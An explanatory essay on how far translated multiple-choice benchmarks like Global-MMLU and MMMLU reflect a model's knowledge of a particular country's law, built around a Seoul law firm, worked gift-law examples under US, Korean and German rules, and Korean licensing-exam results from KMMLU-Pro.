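# Translated AI benchmarks and country-specific professional knowledge, with law as the case

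## What a translated exam score is supposed to show

AI developers measure what a language model knows with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For languages other than English, they often use translated benchmarks, whose questions and answers were written in one language and country and later translated. For example, Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives Claude Fable 5.2's Korean score on Global-MMLU as 99.6% of its English score. Global-MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects in 42 languages.

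A law firm in Seoul that wants a model for research on Korean contract law can infer from that figure that the model handles exam questions about as well in Korean as in English, but almost nothing about how well it knows Korean law. Most of the law questions in the test are about US law, translated into Korean.

The figure has limits even as a measure of Korean. It is a ratio between two accuracies, so a model that scored 90% in English and 89.6% in Korean would get the same figure as one that scored 50% and 49.8%. Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. That is more than the 0.4% gap between Korean and English, so the figure is only precise enough to show that the two are about the same. It also pools every subject in the test, including law.

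### What MMLU contains

Global-MMLU is one of several translations of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test. Each question has four options, lettered A to D, and the model picks one. Accuracy is the share of questions where the model picks the option marked correct in the answer key.

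A model that picks at random gets about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% when MMLU came out, about what a model would get if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%, relying partly on educated guesses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 90.0% for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download.

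Students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. The professional medicine questions, for instance, are practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. For professional law, the paper's reference point is the multistate bar exam, a multiple-choice exam for would-be lawyers in the United States. In one sample question, an encyclopedia salesman drives past a "no salesmen" sign and is hurt when an explosive charge goes off in the driveway. The answer options differ on whether the sign, or the owner's fear of intruders, defeats his claim for damages.

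*LawInstruct* (2024), a study of how to adapt language models to legal text, notes that three of the 57 subjects relate to law. The table gives their sizes in the test set, along with those of accounting and medicine.

| Subject | Test questions | Share of test | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | Torts, criminal law, contracts, property, evidence |
| International law | 121 | 0.9% | Human rights, sovereignty, law of the sea, use of force |
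| Jurisprudence | 108 | 0.8% | Natural law, legal positivism, legal realism |
| All law | 1,763 | 12.6% | |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 2.0% | Auditing, reporting, regulation, valuation |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1.9% | Diagnosis, drug treatment, disease prevention |

The subject counts come from *MMLU* in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool that runs benchmarks. The 57 counts add up to 14,042 questions. Hendrycks and colleagues report 14,079 test questions in their paper, but the 37-question difference changes law's share by only about 0.03 percentage points.

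Professional law is by far the largest subject; the next largest, moral scenarios, has 895 questions. An overall score can still hide a poor result in law. A model that guessed at random on every question in the three law subjects and answered all the others correctly would score 90.6%, which is above the expert level that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated. If a developer averages the 57 subject scores instead of pooling the questions, the same model gets 96.1%, because law is only three of the 57 subjects. The firm in Seoul would therefore need separate law scores, and even those would mostly measure knowledge of American law.

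### How OpenAI made MMMLU

MMMLU is OpenAI's translation of the MMLU test questions into 14 languages, including Korean. OpenAI released it in September 2024, and Makaryan (2024) reported in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* that the company had used professional human translators. According to EvalScope's *MMMLU*, each language has the same 14,042 questions, or 196,588 in all. The correct answers also stay the same. For example, an algebra question about the degree of a field extension has the options 0, 4, 2 and 6 in both English and Arabic, with B as the correct answer.

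Sources disagree about whether MMMLU was translated by people or machines. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large multilingual benchmark of local exam questions, lists MMMLU as machine-translated in a table of earlier benchmarks. OpenAI, which released MMMLU, states in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that professional human translators did the work, though the card mentions 13 languages and the released dataset has 14. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which presents the Global-MMLU benchmark, also describes MMMLU as professionally human-translated. Romanou is an author of both this paper and *INCLUDE-2.0*, and the entry in the 2026 table looks like a slip.

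In a document from before September 2024, "Multilingual MMLU" may refer to an older dataset than MMMLU, so it is worth checking which one was used. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, OpenAI translated MMLU with Azure Translate, a machine translation service, and acknowledged that the translations sometimes lost subtle information.

This matters for the Seoul firm's figure because Singh and colleagues took the Korean questions in Global-MMLU from MMMLU. For Spanish, Google Translate produced the text and paid annotators reviewed and edited it, so Korean and Spanish scores on Global-MMLU rest on different kinds of translation. Neither translation job included replacing American law with Korean or Spanish law.

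### Why developers translate tests

Machine translation is cheap. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a study of how open models perform in Bengali, used a small OpenAI model to translate 20 English benchmarks for about $200. A local benchmark, one whose questions people wrote in and for the country concerned, takes more work. To build *KMMLU*, which covers only Korea, Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) automatically gathered 371,002 questions from Korean exams, discarded about a third of them, and then reviewed the 35,030 test questions by hand to remove copyrighted material.

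A second reason to translate tests is coverage. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) tracks models across languages and aims to include the 100 most spoken, many of which have no test of their own. It fills the gaps with machine translation, which the paper describes as inferior to human translation for this purpose but viable where nothing else exists. That seems reasonable for a tool that compares language ability.

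Developers also want to ask the same questions in every language, which translated tests allow and local tests do not. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on MMLU in English and averaged 81.3% across the MMMLU languages. Because the questions are the same, the 8.7-point gap comes from the model's weaker command of the other languages and any damage done by the translation, not from a harder exam. A gap between MMLU and KMMLU scores can't be read this way, because the Korean questions may be harder. Son and colleagues chose for their test set the questions that human candidates most often got wrong.

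The practice continues. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a project in which the Directorate-General for Translation and a network of master's programmes for translators are localising MMLU into 11 European languages, with students doing part of the work.

### When the right answer depends on the country

Translated questions are comparable because everything except the language stays fixed. In law, that includes the jurisdiction, the territory whose law applies, which may be a country or part of one. The Stanford University Press excerpt from *The Civil Law Tradition* counts one federal and fifty state legal systems in the United States, and a separate system in every other nation.

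In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts rely on earlier judicial decisions (precedent). The main alternative tradition, civil law, rests on comprehensive codes that a legislature enacts, according to a textbook from Flat World Knowledge.

South Korea has a civil-law system whose main sources are statutes such as the Civil Act and the Criminal Act. Court decisions do not formally bind later courts, although lower courts generally follow the Supreme Court, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign companies. An American bar question therefore differs from a Korean one in the rule it applies and often in where a lawyer would look for that rule. Rules can also differ between countries that share a legal tradition. Japan has a Civil Code and South Korea has a Civil Act, and each legislature amends its own.

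Romanou and colleagues sort exam questions into four types by how the answer relates to a place. A region-agnostic question, such as one in pure mathematics or physics, has the same correct answer everywhere. A region-conditional question can have different correct answers in different regions, as with speed limits, voting ages, civil procedure and the requirements for a professional licence. The other two types concern a particular region but have one fixed answer. A region-anchored question asks for something widely documented, such as a major historical event, while a region-embedded question asks for something that mainly local sources record, such as a folk practice. The borders between types are approximate. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to assign the types, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of the questions in a sample.

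The algebra question above is region-agnostic, so its answer key is correct in both Arabic and Korean. The salesman question is region-conditional. It names no jurisdiction, and its answer key follows American rules. Most professional law questions are probably region-conditional too.

Jurisprudence and international law should transfer better to other countries, since legal positivism is the same doctrine everywhere and treaties bind many states. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the United States federal courts, notes that South Korea's constitution gives binding treaties and international law the same effect as domestic law. But the two subjects account for only 229 of the 1,763 law questions, or 13%.

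"Region-conditional" is narrower than "culturally sensitive", the label Singh and colleagues use for questions that need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge to answer. A question on the American Civil War is culturally sensitive but has the same answer in Seoul. Region-conditional questions are the main risk in a translated test because the answer key may be wrong for the reader's country.

A single translated score can therefore mix language skill, general knowledge and local knowledge. Language skill is the ability to read the question in Korean. General knowledge includes anything that holds everywhere, as well as the ability to apply a rule to a set of facts. Local knowledge covers the rules and institutions of one place, which in MMLU's professional law questions is the United States. A model could know Korean law thoroughly and still do badly on these questions because it doesn't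 know American law. Models trained mostly on English text seem more likely to know American law well and Korean law poorly. That should worry the firm, because such a model would get an excellent score on the Korean translation.

Anyone who has to judge such a score, or to produce better evidence, needs to check whether the answers to the translated questions are still right in the country concerned. They also need to see how the same models score on local exams in law, and in accounting and medicine, where only part of the content is country-specific. When a model fails, they need to work out whether the cause is a weak grasp of the language or missing legal knowledge. Another check is proxy validity, meaning how well a translated score can stand in for a local one, which *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where a language serves several countries, the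 evaluator has to choose a legal system. The remaining tasks are to build a test from local licensing exams, keep it up to date as the law changes, and decide how much can be inferred from an exam score about legal work.

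## Checking whether a translated law question still has the right answer

The law firm in Seoul can start by having a Korean lawyer go through the translated questions one at a time and decide whether the option marked in the answer key is also correct in Korea. This doesn't require running a model, and it gives the share of law questions whose key is wrong for Korea, which can't be worked out from any model's score.

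### How to audit a question

1. Name the rule behind the key. Write down which rule makes the marked option correct and which facts in the question the rule depends on.
2. Look up the local rule, in the local language and in the version now in force, and check how the courts apply it.
3. Answer the question under the local rule without looking at the key.
4. Sort the question into one of three groups. *Same answer* means that the marked option is also correct locally. *Different answer* means that another option is correct. *No local equivalent* means that no option is correct under local law, often because the question depends on a doctrine or institution that the country lacks.

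Official English translations are not a safe basis for step 2, because they can lag behind the law. The German government's site Gesetze im Internet carries this warning on its English version of the Civil Code, which includes amendments up to August 2021.

A question can belong to the "same answer" group even when the two countries reach that answer under different rules. In the MMLU question about the salesman and the explosive charge, the keyed answer is that he can recover damages if the owner was responsible for the charge, since American tort law does not allow deadly force merely to protect property. Korea has no special rule about booby traps, but article 750 of its Civil Act makes anyone who unlawfully injures another person liable for the damage. A Korean court would very likely find for the salesman too, though it might reduce the award because he ignored the sign.

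Checking every question is manageable. For *TW-LegalBench*, a benchmark of Taiwanese law, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had two law students label 16,493 exam questions with the statute or treaty each one tests. MMLU's professional law subject is less than a tenth that size, although comparing two legal systems takes longer than labelling questions from one. A firm that only wants to know how large each group is can check a random sample of 200 questions, which gives the estimated shares a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

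### A promised gift under three laws

The following question is a constructed example and does not come from MMLU.

> An aunt writes to her nephew, "I will give you $10,000 on your next birthday," and signs the letter. He phones her to accept and does nothing else because of the promise. Before his birthday she changes her mind. Can he enforce the promise?
>
> (A) Yes, because he accepted a promise that she had put in writing.
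> (B) No, because he gave nothing in exchange for the promise.
> (C) No, because no notary recorded the promise.
> (D) No, because promises between relatives are never binding.

In the United States the answer is B. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, defines consideration in section 71 as a performance or return promise that the parties bargained for. The nephew offered nothing, so the aunt's signature does not make her promise enforceable.

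The facts of the question have to rule out exceptions to the consideration requirement. Under section 90, a court may enforce a promise if the other person reasonably relied on it, for instance by buying a car he could not otherwise afford. This is promissory estoppel, and it is why the nephew in the example does nothing after accepting. Pennsylvania also enforces a signed promise without consideration if the document states that the signer intends to be legally bound. The American answer is therefore correct in most states, but not all.

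In South Korea the answer is A. Under article 554 of the *Civil Act* (Korean Law Information Center), a gift is a contract that takes effect when one person declares an intention to give property for nothing and the other agrees to accept it. Article 555 lets either party withdraw from a gift contract that is not in writing. The aunt put her promise in writing, so she cannot withdraw under article 555.

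The lawyer still has to check the exceptions. Article 556 lets a donor withdraw if the recipient commits a crime against the donor or close family, or neglects a duty to support the donor. Article 557 lets a donor withdraw if her finances have since worsened so much that paying would seriously affect her livelihood. Nothing in the question suggests that either article applies.

A court can also change a rule after an exam board has written a question about it. Article 558 protects gifts that the donor has already handed over. A parent who gave land to a son in 2008 and later fell out with him challenged the article before the Constitutional Court, which upheld it, according to *Once given, gone forever* (2026), a report on a Korean legal website. If the court had struck the article down, some questions about completed gifts would have needed a new answer key.

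In Germany the answer is C. Under section 518 of the Civil Code (in English in *Title 4. Donation*), a promise of a gift is valid only if a notary records it, so a signed letter is not enough. If the aunt pays anyway, the payment cures the defect, according to *Promise to make a gift (Schenkungsversprechen)*, a German lawyer's guide, and she cannot reclaim the money on the ground that no notary was involved.

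| Law | Rule for a promised gift | Can he enforce it? | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (most states) | Needs consideration | No | B |
| South Korea | Needs acceptance; binding if in writing | Yes | A |
| Germany | Needs a notary's record | No | C |

The outcome is the same under American and German law, but the correct option differs because each option gives a reason along with the result. With plain yes-or-no options, a German auditor would put this question in the "same answer" group. Bar exam options very often pair a result with a reason, so an auditor has to check both. The key can also differ between countries that share a language. The same German wording would have key A in Switzerland, where a promise of money only has to be in writing under article 243 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911, droit-bilingue.ch).

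### Two real questions from MMLU

One of the five sample questions that testers can show a model before MMLU's professional law test depends on the same American rule. A son owes a creditor $5,000. His father signs a document promising to pay the debt at $500 a month, pays for five months and stops. The creditor never promised to wait before suing the son, although he did wait. The question is which argument best supports making the father pay the rest.

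The answer marked correct is promissory estoppel, because the creditor relied on the father's promise. The question makes sense only if the promise lacks consideration and the creditor needs another way to enforce it. One wrong option treats the creditor's patience as consideration, and another treats the father's five payments as a substitute for consideration. Under the last, the father is a surety, someone who answers for another person's debt, and adequate consideration supported his written promise.

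Korean law has no such obstacle. Article 428-2 of the Civil Act makes a surety's promise effective if the surety puts it in writing and signs or seals it, and article 453 lets a third party take over a debt by agreement with the creditor. The father is probably bound under one or the other. The surety option is closest to the Korean answer, but the reason it gives includes a requirement that Korean law doesn't have, so the question belongs in the "no local equivalent" group. A model that applied Korean law and picked the surety option would be marked wrong.

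Some questions name the law they test. Singh and colleagues reprint one from professional accounting that begins "Under the Sales Article of the UCC". The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on commercial transactions that American states have adopted. The question is when a seller implicitly guarantees that goods suit a buyer's particular purpose, and the correct answer is that the seller must know both the purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. Korea's Civil Act has a different rule for faulty goods, article 580, which makes the seller liable for defects that the buyer did not know of and could not have been expected to notice. The original answer is still right in a Korean translation because the question specifies American law. An auditor should count such questions separately, because they don't unfairly penalise a model for applying Korean law, but they test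 only knowledge of American law.

### How the score goes wrong

In a hypothetical audit of 100 translated questions, the Seoul firm puts 60 in the "same answer" group, 30 in "different answer" and 10 in "no local equivalent". Suppose one model knows American law perfectly but no Korean law. Another knows Korean law perfectly, always answers by it, and guesses when none of the four options is correct under Korean law.

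On the translated test, the American-law model gets all 100 questions right. The Korean-law model gets the 60 with shared answers right, misses the 30 where the rules differ, and by luck gets 2.5 of the 10 that have no Korean answer, for a score of 62.5. The firm then drops those 10 questions and corrects the key for the rest.

| Model | American key, 100 questions | Korean key, 90 questions |
|---|---|---|
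| Knows only American law | 100% | 67% |
| Knows only Korean law | 62.5% | 100% |

The order of the two models reverses. The American-law model loses no marks for not knowing Korean law, because the American rule is enough to answer every question, while the Korean-law model loses marks for answering correctly under Korean law. In general, if *s* is the share of questions with the same answer and *n* the share with no local equivalent, a model that answers perfectly by local law can expect a score of only *s* + *n*/4.

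A model that knew both systems would be the firm's best choice. To score 100%, it would have to apply American law to questions written in Korean, most of which name no country. It would then get the same score as the model that knows no Korean law.

Local exams contain questions that depend on local rules. Son and colleagues took ten questions per subject from a machine-translated Korean MMLU and from their own KMMLU, and two of the researchers rated each question. They judged that 20.4% of the KMMLU sample needed knowledge of Korean customs, norms or law. One KMMLU question is about the minimum distance that regulations require between an apartment building and the edge of a road, and MMLU has no questions of that kind.

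A question from Taiwan shows how a model that seems competent can fail when the answer depends on a local rule. A parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the shop money as an advance on the inheritance, so the estate is NT$4.5 million, and the son who studied abroad receives half of it, NT$2.25 million. All 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested got the question wrong, 11 of them by splitting only the cash.

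### What Global-MMLU's annotators found

The closest thing to a published audit of MMLU is Singh and colleagues' annotation for Global-MMLU. 200 professional and volunteer annotators reviewed 2,850 questions in English, 50 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. At least three people reviewed each question, and more than three reviewed 96.4% of them.

The annotators tagged questions whose correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A tag counted if at least half of a question's reviewers applied it. The 792 questions (28%) with at least one tag were classed as culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7% required only regional knowledge and 32.7% only cultural knowledge. Among the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. Annotators also marked questions whose answer could change over time, which made up only 2.4%.

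For professional law, Singh and colleagues plot the share in a chart but print no number. In the chart of their 2025 conference version, which runs from the least to the most culturally sensitive subject, professional law is ninth from the top. The totals that they do print give a minimum:

- The 13 humanities subjects, which include professional law, have 442 culturally sensitive questions.
- World religions and moral scenarios account for 100 of these and formal logic for none, which leaves 342 for ten subjects.
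- Four of the ten rank above professional law. They can have at most 49 each, or 196 together.
- The remaining 146 or more belong to professional law and the five subjects below it, so professional law has at least 25.

At least half of the 50 professional law questions are therefore culturally sensitive. The true figure could be much higher.

Even an exact figure would not measure the share of questions whose answer key is wrong in Korea. Singh and colleagues labelled the English questions once and copied the labels to the other 41 languages, so a question's label is the same in every language. The label also covers questions whose answer is the same everywhere. In the chart, jurisprudence ranks as more sensitive than professional law because the annotators' guidelines count the philosophy of law as cultural knowledge.

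The label can miss questions too. Singh and colleagues recruited their paid annotators for language proficiency, and nothing suggests they sought lawyers. Someone without legal training could easily read the salesman question, which mentions no place, as a matter of common sense. The guidelines list laws and regulations as regional knowledge, but their example is the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which they describe as specific to the area where it was created. Creative Commons wrote the current version of that licence for use worldwide. Reviewers agreed on most subjects, but people without legal training can make the same mistake about the law.

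The sample also includes only 50 professional law questions, 3% of that subject's total, and a share of one half estimated from 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Because every subject contributes 50 questions, professional law makes up 1.8% of the sample but 10.9% of the test, so the culturally sensitive share of the whole test is probably above 28%.

I would put least weight on the 2.4%.

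The category covers about 68 questions, although the sample contains 150 from the three law subjects, and any legal rule can change. For example, Korea added article 428-2, on written suretyship, to its Civil Act only in February 2015. The annotators were probably thinking of questions about current leaders or statistics, since Singh and colleagues define the category that way.

### What better translation can repair

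Human reviewers improve machine-translated questions. In Global-MMLU, they edited 36.9% of the samples they reviewed, and humanities questions needed the longest edits, partly because those questions are the longest.

Legal terms are harder to translate than ordinary vocabulary because some have no counterpart. Suppose option B in the gift example read "No, because there was no consideration." A Spanish translator might choose *causa*, which the Spanish Civil Code requires for a contract. But under article 1274, the giver's generosity counts as the *causa* of a gift, so the translated option would no longer state the American rule, and it would be false in Spain. *Contraprestación*, something given in return, is a better choice. A Korean translator can use *yagin*, a term for consideration that Korean lawyers know from comparative law. Both translations are accurate, but Spanish and Korean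 law still have no doctrine of consideration.

A small change of wording can also turn a right option into a wrong one. The official English text of article 555 concerns a gift contract "which is not in writing". A Korean judgment on legalengine.co.kr, a database of translated court decisions, quotes the same article as applying when "the intention of donation is not indicated in writing". The aunt's intention is in writing, but the nephew accepted by phone, so the contract as a whole is not. Someone relying on the official English could conclude that she may withdraw, and mark option A wrong. The Supreme Court's reading supports option A. In another judgment on the same site, it held that a document is enough if it clearly shows the donor's intention, and accepted a certificate of sale that disguised a gift.

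The English version of that Supreme Court judgment also has errors. It gives the purpose of article 555 as preventing "decent donation", where the intended meaning must be rash giving, and in places it cites the provision as article 55. A bilingual lawyer would catch both mistakes, but a fluent reader without legal training might miss the second.

To test how much translation matters, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate Taiwan's 2024 exam questions into English and Simplified Chinese, using an official court glossary for the English, and gave them to GPT-4o. Its average accuracy stayed about the same, but it did better on some laws and worse on others. In English, it improved on Taiwan's rules about officials' declarations of assets, which borrow from American law, and did worse on areas with local numerical thresholds, such as tax and labour disputes. In the Simplified Chinese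 version, Claude often replaced formal terms with everyday ones, which helped with estate and gift tax but hurt with land rights and business income tax. These results cover only one model and one year's exams, but they are a reason to check translations law by law, since gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

Editing may also change scores less than its cost suggests. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) compared machine-translated and human-edited Latvian versions of 112 MMLU questions in *LAG-MMLU*. Editing raised average accuracy across six models from 71.3% to 74.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one question, about the colour of the ocean in an American nursery rhyme about Columbus, the editor corrected the Latvian, but the answer ("blue") still came from a rhyme that a Latvian child has no reason to know.

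Even when a bar exam question is translated perfectly, its answer key still follows American law. A careful translator could make the key right in any language by adding "under American law" to every professional law question, but the score on a Korean translation would still not measure knowledge of Korean law.

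## Comparing translated and local scores in law, accounting and medicine

An audit shows the Seoul firm how many answer keys are wrong for Korea, but measuring how much worse a model does on questions that come from Korea requires giving the same model both the translated test and a Korean one.

In early tests, GPT-4 appeared to do much better on the American bar exam than on the Korean one. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated American bar exam, a percentile that other researchers later disputed. That month Law&Company, a Korean legal technology company, gave GPT-4 the 150 multiple-choice questions from Korea's 12th bar exam. It got 34% right, as Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Taking the Bar Exam... Scored Over Half Correct*. But the American exam was in English and the Korean one in Korean, so GPT-4 may have missed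 many of the Korean questions because of the language.

### Two tests in the same language

*From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' accuracy in law, accounting and medicine on two sets of questions, both in Korean. One is the Korean part of MMMLU, and the other is KMMLU-Pro, the paper's own local benchmark of 2,822 questions from the licensing exams for 14 Korean professions.

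| Field | Subjects from Korean MMMLU | Korean licences in the same field |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Professional law, jurisprudence, international law | Judicial scrivener, lawyer, public labour attorney, patent attorney (696 questions) |
| Accounting | Professional accounting | Public accountant, tax accountant, customs broker (605) |
| Medicine | Professional medicine, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, anatomy | Physician, dentist, pharmacist, herb pharmacist, doctor of Korean medicine (1,205) |

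Hong and colleagues list the MMMLU subjects but not the licences they matched to them, so the last column uses the headings they group the licences under elsewhere.

Scores on the translated and local tests differed little in medicine and much more in law. The paper's explanation is that medical knowledge is largely the same across countries, while the translated law questions follow American standards. Most of those questions come from professional law, so the translated law test is close to an American bar exam.

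The size of the law gap is harder to determine because Hong and colleagues plot the scores in a chart without printing the values. They make no specific claim about accounting. The firm could run the tests itself, since both datasets are public and there are only 2,459 law questions. Hong and colleagues spent about $4,000 on access to commercial models for a much larger set of tests.

### Scores on each Korean exam

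Hong and colleagues report each model's accuracy on every Korean exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, met the pass criteria for 12 of the 14 licences, more than any other model. The table shows its results in law and accounting and on the physician exam, with the numbers of correct answers calculated from the percentages.

| Exam | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
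| Judicial scrivener | 198 | 99 | 50.0% |
| Lawyer (bar exam) | 150 | 84 | 56.0% |
| Patent attorney | 109 | 81 | 74.3% |
| Public labour attorney | 239 | 185 | 77.4% |
| **All law** | 696 | 449 | 64.5% |
| Public accountant | 208 | 164 | 78.8% |
| Tax accountant | 238 | 167 | 70.2% |
| Customs broker | 159 | 120 | 75.5% |
| **All tax and accounting** | 605 | 451 | 74.5% |
| Physician | 150 | 139 | 92.7% |

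Judicial scriveners prepare court filings and property registrations, and the United States has no direct equivalent. Of the four exams in the law group, only the judicial scrivener and bar exams are entirely about law. Korea's patent attorney exam also tests natural science, and its labour attorney exam includes economics and management. Claude answered 183 of 348 questions (52.6%) correctly on the two law-only exams, so the pooled score of 64.5% probably overstates its knowledge of Korean law.

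The bar exam is the most relevant row for a firm that practises contract law. It has 150 questions, so the 56.0% score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, too wide to distinguish models with similar scores.

Other models show the same order of fields:

| Model | Law | Tax and accounting | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning on) | 64.5% | 74.5% | 92.7% |
| o1 | 60.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% |
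| GPT-4.1 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 94.7% |
| o3 | 55.5% | 68.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.3% | 65.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning on) | 42.7% | 51.7% | 88.7% |

The physician scores span at most 8 points and the law scores almost 22. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, scores within 4 points of Claude on the physician exam but 22 points below it in law. A buyer who chose by the average over all 14 exams would also pick the wrong model for legal work, because OpenAI's o1 has the highest average (78.1% against Claude's 77.7%) but answered 25 fewer law questions correctly than Claude.

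These scores alone can't show that Korean law is the problem, because the law exams might be harder than the medical ones. The translated scores are needed too, although there are several objections to comparing the two sets. The Korean scores also contain a clue about why models fail.

### Where longer reasoning helps

Hong and colleagues compared 11 pairs of models. In each pair, one version reasons by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, and the other doesn't. Reasoning brought a statistically significant improvement in 9 pairs on the public accountant exam, but in only one pair on the judicial scrivener exam and one on the bar exam. The scrivener improvement was in a very small Qwen model, which rose from 19.2% to 25.3%, barely above guessing.

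With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 68.3% to 78.8% on the accountant exam but fell from 55.6% to 50.0% on the scrivener exam. The drop was 11 questions, which could be chance.

Hong and colleagues also varied how much text Claude and Qwen3-32B could write before answering. They averaged two responses per question for Claude and four for Qwen. Both models were more accurate overall when allowed to write more, but they improved very little on the scrivener exam.

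A plausible explanation is that the scrivener exam depends on recall and the accountant exam more on calculation. A model that knows how depreciation works can compute a machine's book value if it has room to do the arithmetic, but it can't calculate the deadline for objecting to a court order if it never learned the rule. Bar questions also require reasoning, since the candidate has to apply a rule to a set of facts, but that doesn't help a model that starts from the wrong rule or doesn't know one.

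This remains a guess because Hong and colleagues didn't sort the questions into recall and calculation, and some of their material complicates it. Their sample question from the accountant exam asks which statement about stock splits under article 329-2 of the Commercial Act is correct. Answering it, by knowing that a split needs a special resolution of the shareholders, requires only recall of Korean law. The tax accountant exam also covers a lot of tax law, yet DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 60.5% on it, against 42.4% for DeepSeek V3. Dividing the accountant exam into questions with and without arithmetic and comparing the gains could settle the matter.

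A slower, more expensive reasoning mode is unlikely to make up for rules a model doesn't know, so the firm would do better to spend the money on giving the model the text of the statutes.

### What else differs between the tests

If the firm's candidate model scored 80% on the translated law questions and 55% on the Korean law exams, the 25-point gap would include the effect of American law, but also the effects of every other difference between the two sets of questions.

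Medicine can serve as a control. If the same model scores 92% on the translated medical questions and 88% on the Korean medical exams, the gap there is 4 points. Writing *T* for translated accuracy and *L* for local accuracy, the firm can calculate

(*T*law − *L*law) − (*T*med − *L*med) = 25 − 4 = 21 points.

The subtraction removes anything that lowers local scores by the same amount in both fields, such as a scoring program that misreads some answers to the Korean exams. The 21 points still include any effect that is larger in law than in medicine, whether or not it is related to jurisdiction.

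Questions on Korean licensing exams generally have five options, while MMLU's have four, so a lucky guess is less likely. For a model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the fifth option lowers the expected score by (1 − *k*)/20. Claude's 56.0% on the bar exam corresponds to a *k* of 45%, so the fifth option lowered its score by about 2.8 points. On the physician exam, it lowered the score by about half a point. This confound biases the comparison toward Hong and colleagues' conclusion, but it explains only two or three points.

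If Hong and colleagues removed the Korean questions that models find easy, that would itself have lowered the local scores. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Korean exam questions with images, lists KMMLU-Pro among the benchmarks filtered this way. According to its table, KMMLU-Pro's makers removed questions that at least four of seven small models could answer.

Hong and colleagues describe that filter only for KMMLU-Redux, a companion benchmark of technical qualification exams, where it removed 38.6% of the questions. For KMMLU-Pro, they looked for overlap with web text, found none and kept all 2,822 questions. The bar exam and the lawyer section of KMMLU-Pro both have 150 multiple-choice questions, which supports their account, because a filter for easy questions would almost certainly have removed some. Son is an author of both papers, so the later table probably contains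 a mistake.

Even without a filter, the Korean law exams may be harder than the American bar questions in MMLU while the Korean medical exams are no harder than MMLU's medical questions. I think this is the most serious objection to the comparison, because the medical control can't remove it. Scores from human candidates would help. If candidates in each country average 60% on their own exam, a model that scores 80% on the American exam and 55% on the Korean one is well above the average American candidate but below the average Korean one.

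High scores may also make a difference in knowledge look smaller than it is. When a model gets more than 90% on both medical tests, its two scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other.

The MMLU questions have been public since 2020, so models may have seen many of them in English, along with the answers, and may still recognise them in Korean translation. Such contamination would raise the translated scores and widen the gap with the local ones.

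Hong and colleagues took most of KMMLU-Pro from recent official exam papers and found no matching passages in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text. This is useful but limited evidence that models hadn't trained on the questions, because companies that make commercial models don't publish their training data. The questions for lawyers, physicians, dentists and pharmacists came from two datasets that other researchers had released in 2024, so early-2025 models could have been trained on them.

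A second measurement of the bar exam weakly supports that suspicion. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.3% on the bar questions in KMMLU-Pro. It scored 45.3% on the 14th Korean bar exam, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Legal Assistant 'SuperLawyer' Achieves First Passing Score on Bar Exam* (2025). The newer exam may have been harder, or the testers may have worded their instructions differently. With 150 questions in each, the 8-point difference could also be due to chance.

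If Korea amends a statute after a model's training data ends, an answer based on the old rule will be wrong on the following year's exam. This affects law and tax far more than anatomy. A low score for this reason still matters to the firm, but the firm would fix outdated knowledge of Korean law differently from a tendency to apply American law.

Some models do worse on the same questions when the instructions are in Korean. Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 58.1% on KMMLU-Pro with English instructions and 28.7% with Korean ones. Hong and colleagues note that the Llama-4 models ended their replies with an English phrase, "The best answer is", where the instructions asked for a different format, so the scoring program probably missed many of their answers. A comparison of two tests is more reliable if both use the same instructions and scoring program, and if someone reads a sample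 of the replies.

A model can sometimes pick the right option without reading the question. In a 2026 study of 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For 11.8% of the questions, it picked the right option in all eight orders tested. Random guessing would do that for about 0.2 questions in the entire set, on average.

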